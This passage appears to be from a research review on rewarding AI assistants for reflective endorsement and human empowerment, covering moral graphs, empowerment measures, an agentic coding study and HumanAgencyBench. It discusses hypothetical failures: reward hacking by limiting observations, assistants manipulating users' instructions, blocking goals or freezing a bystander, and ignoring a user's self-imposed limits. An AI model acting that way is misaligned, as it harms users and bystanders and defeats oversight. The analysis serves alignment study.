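When participants saw their own value next to a wiser and a less wise neighbor, 89% said their value's position was fair. An appendix to the paper describes this as people endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. That overstates the result, because people can think they lost a vote fairly and still think the winning value is wrong.

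Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the graph would bring out the wisdom of people with relevant experience, without anyone having to choose the experts. They looked at 60 conversations with participants who had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is only one value, which came up in only about 13 of those conversations.

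The researchers also tested whether the values apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants approved of cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalize. It could equally mean that many cards were agreeable enough to suit any question, which would be a problem for a method meant to give precise guidance.

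### Structured values and the models trained on them

Edelman and colleagues treat the moral graph as an example of a "thick model of value". Such a model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values are right, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. It might exclude anything that is only a means to something else, such as getting rich, or require a norm to come from the practice of a real community. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one. For instance, a person torn between honesty and tact may settle on respect for the listener, which explains when each should take priority.

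They contrast values cards with lists of written principles, which many developers now use. Suppose a student asks a model instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could hand over the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three could count as helpful. A values card would list what to look for, such as signs that the student can now do the next problem unaided, though that only helps if the card is the right one for this student.

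Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. Three of the paper's core contributors, Edelman, Klingefjord and Lowe, also designed the moral graph, so the paper's praise for that method isn't independent support.

Two projects have trained models on structured values, though neither used people's reflections as the reward. Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had a language model reason about what deserves attention in "harmful", "heavy" and "exploratory" questions, then write replies based on that reasoning. They trained WiseLLama only on the resulting synthetic conversations. It labels each passage of a reply with the value that supposedly guided it. *Wise AI*, Klingefjord's funding proposal for the project, promised an evaluation by crowd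 workers and an academic paper. The final report on the proposal's page gives no results, and the model's page says that no paper accompanies it.

More recently, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used the values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified across cultures. For each value, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanged model, on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one closer to the value than the other. They also built a test from 132 pairs of conflicting values, with a realistic dilemma for each pair. The adapters make it possible to adjust which values a model favors, but the training pairs show only which reply better fits a value, not whether the user would stand by that value after thinking about it.

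| Design | What it stores | What it rewards | Has it trained a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | one person's whole conversation | behavior the person would probably approve of | no |
| Moral graph | values cards and arrows between them | replies that follow the top value for the context (proposed) | not in the 2024 study |
| WiseLLama-8B | synthetic conversations labeled with values | replies based on the values a model identified | yes |
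| One adapter per Schwartz value | pairs of replies | the reply closer to the chosen value | yes |

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training on a moral graph by identifying the context of a conversation, looking up the highest-ranked value for that context, and having people or a model rate how well each reply follows that value. The value would change with the context, for example if a user who wanted advice begins to panic. They also imagine a far more capable AI system adding arrows to the graph, with people checking each one, and call this "a kind of process-based moral supervision". This approach would have the same weakness as other process supervision, since people can check a step only if they understand it.

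### When the interviewer steers

An AI system that helps people reflect also influences what they conclude. Five of the 21 participants in the apple study reconsidered what respect meant after the system suggested features they hadn't mentioned. Blair and colleagues count this in favor of the dialogue, and they may be right, since a friend's question can also lead someone to reconsider. But the study can't show whether each participant noticed something important or went along with a suggestion.

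The moral graph is more vulnerable to persuasion. GPT-4 wrote its stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues call this an obvious drawback and say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. They hope to replace the invented stories with real ones from participants' own conversations. The graph contained only one small cycle, meaning a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the one before it and the first is judged wiser than the last. The near absence of cycles is reassuring to the extent that participants read stories favoring changes in both directions.

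Researchers could measure the effect by randomly varying the model's suggestions. The model might ask one group of students about working alone and a similar group about sleep. If the first group ends up wanting hints and the second wants full proofs, the difference comes from the model's questions.

The problem so far is bias, because the interviewers were ready-made models that weren't rewarded for leading people one way or the other. Training could add an incentive to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system whose reward depends on the user's current instructions and adds up over time. Like the video app scored on moment-by-moment tastes, it can earn more reward by changing what the user asks for, such as from honest criticism to encouragement. Similarly, a policy that ran its own reflective interviews could learn to steer people toward standards that are easy to meet.

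Using an interviewer that is separate from the policy and never trained on the policy's reward would remove most of this incentive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more ambitious design, in which the system compares ways of acting under the same instructions but has no preference about which instructions it gets, so it would have no reason to persuade the user to change them. They add that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

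If people partly form their preferences while answering questions, as Kanwal and Tran argue, then ordinary ratings such as a thumbs-up aren't neutral either. People's answers can change depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. But reflective methods that involve arguing with the user for fifteen minutes have more influence to account for.

### Reflection without a single end point

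The research that Kanwal and Tran review gives reasons to doubt that there is one thing a person would endorse, as the idea of rewarding what people would endorse suggests. People tend to prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when both are far away, but take the smaller one when it is immediately available. A student who thinks carefully on Sunday may want only hints all week, then think just as carefully at eleven on Thursday night and want the proof. More reflection on either day might only make the student more certain of that day's preference.

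Larger changes raise the same difficulty. If an AI system turns someone into a conspiracy theorist, that person may reflect for hours and endorse the change, because their reasons for endorsing it come from their new beliefs. In the dynamic reward model from the previous section, reflection starts from a cognitive state θ, and different starting states can lead to different conclusions.

Klingefjord and colleagues reply that their method doesn't need an end point. They contrast it with coherent extrapolated volition, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wished to be. A moral graph records only whether one value improves on another in one context. In about 4% of cases, participants could not reconcile two values, so the model had to choose between them. For conflicts over who wins, the researchers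 would fall back on separate personalized models or on voting.

People can judge a small change in their values more easily than the end result of many changes. But a series of small changes can still lead to a value they would have rejected if asked about it directly, and the changes they consider depend on the stories the model writes. A simple safeguard would be to show people the value at the end of a long chain next to the one they started with, and ask about only those two.

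### People who would rather not reflect

Many people asking for help, such as a student with homework due in the morning, don't want a conversation about their values. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, users themselves often asked Claude for a verdict. A system that answered every request with questions would annoy them, and rewarding it more for getting people to reflect would reinforce the habit.

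The designs partly avoid this by interviewing people once and reusing the answers. A student could answer questions for fifteen minutes in September and not be asked more until something important changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also leave simple tasks to ordinary preferences, so people wouldn't have to examine their values to write a shopping list. Someone may still want an assistant to plan every dinner after thinking about it, and a reward for endorsement should respect that.

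A developer could give users who never agree to the interview whatever other users chose after reflection, but people who volunteer to discuss their values with a chatbot may want different things from people who don't. The experiments can't measure any such difference because everyone in them had signed up for a study.

### Whose idea of good reflection

Designers also have to decide what good reflection looks like, and that decision may introduce an unstated view of how people should live. For example, in a transcript from Klingefjord and colleagues' paper, a participant answered the abortion question by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl shouldn't do it. The chatbot asked about the participant's own life and faith, then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users live by their religious beliefs.

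The participant accepted this for Christians only, saying that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot answered that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, but the participant still refused. The chatbot then asked about the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot submitted the value. The transcript shows no revised card. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the point of collecting cards was to build a shared target for a model that everyone would use.

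The paper presents this dialogue as a success, in which the interview got past an ideological statement to the value underneath. But the participant's main claim was about what other people must not do, and the format has no way to record such a claim. The researchers' prompt for detecting ideology lists strong judgments about other people's lives as one of its signs. A believer could reasonably say that the process had replaced a moral conviction with a personal interest in religion.

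Proponents respond that participants who began with ideological statements felt as well represented by their values as everyone else did. Edelman and colleagues add that restricting the form of values does not restrict their content, and that without such restrictions slogans dominate. They also think no method is neutral, since a developer who trains on clicks or ratings has decided that those are what matter.

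The survey result deserves some weight, though people may rate a process generously when they have just spent fifteen minutes on it. The claim about form is less convincing, because a format built around what an individual pays attention to suits some moralities better than others, and it fits poorly with a belief in commandments that apply to everyone. No method is neutral, which is a reason to prefer methods whose assumptions are visible but doesn't show that this method's assumptions are right. A participant can read a values card and object to it, as this one did, whereas it is very hard to find out what a preference reward model learned from a particular comparison. Being able to object protects participants only if their objections lead to changes in the card.

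Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system is giving someone real moral help or subtly manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected by an AI assistant negotiate the standards it should meet. Designers would then no longer decide alone, but the people negotiating would first have to agree on who takes part and what counts as a good reason.

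## Rewarding the user's ability to choose and act

Reflective interviews take up people's time, and the questions can influence the answers. Another family of designs rewards an assistant for keeping or widening the range of things the user can bring about, without asking what the user wants, since a wider range should help with almost any goal. The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 to describe how much influence an agent has over its surroundings.

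### Counting choices in bits

Empowerment is the most information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the person's action, S′ is the state of the world some steps later, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(S′) is an onlooker's uncertainty about the later state before seeing the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty left after seeing it. Their difference, called mutual information, is large when different actions reliably lead to different results.

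Suppose a wheelchair user can leave a hallway through any of four doors, each leading to a different room. If they pick each door equally often and always get through, the onlooker starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty and ends with none, so empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the doors, the person can reliably reach only two rooms, and empowerment drops to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An assistant can change the person's empowerment without knowing which room they want.

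| What the assistant does | Rooms the person can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 bit |
| Clears one door | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Clears both doors | 4 | 2 bits |
| Clears both doors, then steers the wheelchair into a room itself | none | 0 bits |

In the last row, the person may end up in a room they like, but nothing they do affects which room that is. Unreliable controls also lower empowerment. With two open doors and a wheelchair that goes through the wrong one 10% of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

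### Helping without guessing the goal

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants on a variant called effective empowerment:

E = average of Σ γᵗ · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the human's action at time t, s_t is the current situation, and s⁺ is the situation a random number of steps later. γ is a number below 1 that makes the near future count more. This version drops the maximum and measures the influence of what the person actually does. Someone who takes one door half the time, two others a quarter of the time each, and never the fourth has 1.5 bits instead of 2.

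That makes it much easier to estimate, because the assistant only has to watch the person. Oddly, it also means that a person who always goes to the kitchen scores zero even when every door is open.

The method trains neural networks to estimate how likely each later situation is, with and without knowing the human's action. The assistant's reward is

r = log [ P(s⁺ | s, human's action) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

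If choosing the kitchen door raises the chance of reaching the kitchen from 25% to 100%, the assistant's reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

In one test, the assistant moved blocks around a grid while a simulated human tried to reach a goal. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as AvE, an older method that estimates empowerment from random simulated moves. With more blocks it did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random. The other test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and a simulated human trained to imitate recorded play. The table shows the reward the pair earned in three kitchens.

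| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most useful baseline because the rival methods rarely beat it. Effective empowerment beat it by 21% to 40%. In one kitchen, the empowerment assistant learned to wait for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

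Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what people want:

√E ≤ (β / e) · J

J is the average reward the human achieves across many possible goals, β measures how reliably the human picks better actions, and e is about 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes a long horizon, a human who can eventually reach every state, and goals spread evenly over all possible states. It depends most on the assumption about goals, which is also the least realistic.

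### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Several of the same researchers adapted the idea to language models. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, start from a common complaint about coding assistants: they suggest a large block of code, the programmer accepts it, and then the programmer has to repair the part that rested on a wrong guess. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to complete only what is obvious. It takes a program someone has already written, cuts it off at a random point, and picks the longest continuation for which

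−log₂ π̂(continuation | code so far) < η

where π̂ is the probability a language model gives to that text. With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.40, the running product is 0.97, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.35, so the continuation ends after three tokens. The assistant then learns to imitate these continuations.

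Training does not use an empowerment reward, so this applies the idea more loosely than the Overcooked experiment does. The argument is that predictable typing carries little information about how the program will turn out, so if the assistant does that typing, the programmer gets to the next real decision sooner. The mathematics supports only the first claim. A token's unpredictability is an upper limit on its influence, so predictable tokens have little influence, but an unpredictable one, such as a variable name, may not matter either.

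Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with another language model playing the programmer. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test with these assistants and with the best alternative. The alternatives included untrained assistants and assistants trained on suggestions of fixed or random length.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
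|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | Qwen3, 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | Qwen3, 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen3, 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen3, 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower won every comparison, though by less than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports an "average" gain of 192% over an assistant trained on 20-token suggestions, but that figure matches only one of the six pairings. The average across all six is about 107%. No baseline had the programmer working alone, so some of the alternatives may have been worse than no help.

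They also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted (9.6 per suggestion, compared with 12.9).

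But the untrained assistant made many more suggestions than the Empower assistant (333 per person compared with 208), so people accepted more of its suggestions in total, about 21 each compared with 17. The Empower assistant in this study was also much less strict than the one in the simulations, because its η of 4 allows continuations with a probability as low as 6%. The main results measure what people liked and kept, not whether they solved more problems or could do more afterward, which is what empowerment is supposed to be about.

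### Options nobody needs

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain why influence over many states can be worthless. For example, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is. They then construct a case where such influence is worthless.

A person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can either make the goals reachable or block them and switch on a board of seven toggles that do nothing useful. With the board, the person has eight options at each step (flip one toggle or none), which gives 3 · log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. If the goals are reachable, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. An assistant maximizing empowerment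 will therefore block the goals and switch on the board.

Effective empowerment partly avoids this problem because its score is based on actual behavior. A person pursuing a goal would ignore the toggles, so they would add nothing to the score. But if the person started fiddling with them out of boredom, the score would go up again.

Both versions also fail in another way. Suppose someone rewires the wheelchair so that each door button leads to the wrong room. The buttons still lead reliably to four different rooms, so empowerment is still 2 bits, but a person who presses the kitchen button never gets to the kitchen. They could learn the new layout, but the score doesn't account for the effort that would take.

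These cases are deliberately extreme. In 50,000 random situations without useless toggles or rewired controls, the rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on attainable goals was 0.58, so the two measures are related but far from interchangeable.

Training could make the mismatch worse. The Overcooked method adds up its reward over time, so an assistant can learn to make early moves that increase its reward later. MONA removes this incentive. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant that can limit its own observations might hack the reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues would keep such measurements out of training. They propose monitoring deployed systems with two figures from interaction logs: how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, and how often they would achieve a goal by chance.

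### Counting goals instead of states

The obvious repair is to count what people could achieve if they tried. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it, reduced for delay, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. ζ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Four certain goals still give 2 bits and two still give 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 · 0.25) = 0 bits, because the measure strongly favors reliability. The toggles add nothing, since no goal depends on them.

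The assistant still doesn't need to know the person's actual goal, but it does need a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, point out that an assistant could game the choice of list. If the list were padded with trivial goals, the problem with the toggles would return.

Heitzig and Potham also combine power across people:

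P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

where the sum runs over everyone affected and a larger ξ gives more weight to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, P is only 0.68, although the total is the same. Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI system trying to raise this number would have reasons to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they leave the experiments to a companion paper.

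### When helping the user limits someone else

Most empowerment experiments include only one human. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander, who shares a five-by-five grid with the user, the assistant, walls and boxes. The researchers tested each kind of assistant on 100 random layouts and measured whether the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

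| What the assistant can do | Harmed the bystander, trained on the user's empowerment | Harmed the bystander, trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Their definition counts any loss as harm, so the rates don't show how serious the harm was. Some assistants stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never had a reason to go there.

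Rewarding empowerment therefore harmed others less than inferring the user's goal did, at least for the most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment assistant's reward was already calculated as if the bystander would move at random, so that assistant had less to gain from freezing them.

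They also tried rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's results got significantly worse. Adding the two scores also requires deciding how much each person counts. Myers and colleagues note that flipping the formula's sign would produce an assistant that takes power away from a chosen person, such as a political opponent.

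### Scoring chatbots on six behaviors

Nobody can list every state that might follow a conversation about quitting a job. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) instead score six behaviors that they expect to support human agency. They define agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future through action. For each behavior, a language model wrote 500 user messages. OpenAI's o3 started each reply at 10 points and deducted points for each fault. The table shows results for 25 models.

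| Behavior | Average score | How models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2% | 62–81% for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1; under 10% for 12 older models |
| Respects the user's unusual values | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% | xAI highest, at 50.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, xAI 17.8% |
| Encourages learning | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
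| Keeps social boundaries | 33.0% | 89–94% for the Claude 3.5 models, 12–24% for the Claude 4 models |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, such as a user's wish to put palindromes ahead of money. Claude 4 scored lower than Claude 3.5 on social boundaries, so newer models don't automatically do better. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current ones.

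To check o3's judgments, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with their average was 0.58, while an individual person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. By that standard o3 is a reasonable judge, but the low agreement among people shows that they don't share one idea of what supports agency.

Sturgeon and colleagues say developers shouldn't optimize for these scores, and the learning test shows why. In that test, a reply loses 7 points for giving a complete solution and 4 for asking no guiding questions. These deductions are fair there because the simulated users ask for guidance without the answer. If a developer used the same rule as a reward everywhere, it would also penalize Reply B, the full proof, when an engineer only needs the result. A model could also keep the 4 points by asking pointless questions.

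### Developers' rules on dependence

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Under it, Claude need not teach someone who only wants working code, but it should help someone who relies on it for emotional support find other support as well. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section discouraging isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant to its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave.

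Written rules can become a training reward. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges which of two replies better follows a set of principles, and its choices replace human ratings. Anthropic has said that Claude also uses the current constitution to write and rank training examples. The rules on reliance therefore probably affect training, but the two companies' documents don't show how much such a rule counts when following it would make a user less satisfied.

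Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose an "Agency Principle" under which the judging model would favor replies that help young people solve a problem themselves over replies that offer an immediate solution or unconditional comfort. They haven't tested it. A rule like this could easily become paternalistic, and Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would let users choose between an assistant that supports their long-term development and one that simply follows instructions.

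### Delegation, commitments and false beliefs

People often want to delegate tasks such as booking a trip, but a simple measure of agency would count this as a loss because they have less influence over the details. The coding experiment suggests that an assistant can address this by taking over the steps a person would have taken anyway and stopping where they might have chosen differently. This works less well when the predictable choice is important. For example, most programmers may accept a default privacy setting, but that doesn't mean the assistant should pick it without asking.

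The time horizon also matters. An engineer who gets the full proof does less over the next five minutes but may be able to do more over the next week. The opposite could be true for a student with an exam coming up.

People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues mention a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely, and say an assistant shouldn't stand in the way. Alice wanted to remove an option when she asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, but an assistant rewarded for her empowerment would have a reason to ignore that instruction. Raising a child and eating well are also goals, so counting goals helps, but only if someone has listed them.

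Being able to act is also different from having accurate beliefs or one's own values, and Sharma and colleagues treat these separately in their study of disempowerment. A user whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory can still go through any of the four doors, so their empowerment is still 2 bits. Some false beliefs could lower Heitzig and Potham's measure, because it depends on how people would actually pursue each goal. Someone who wrongly thinks the kitchen is behind the third door is less likely to get there. But the measure treats all possible goals alike, so it doesn't show whether the user wanted to go to the kitchen before the assistant suggested it.
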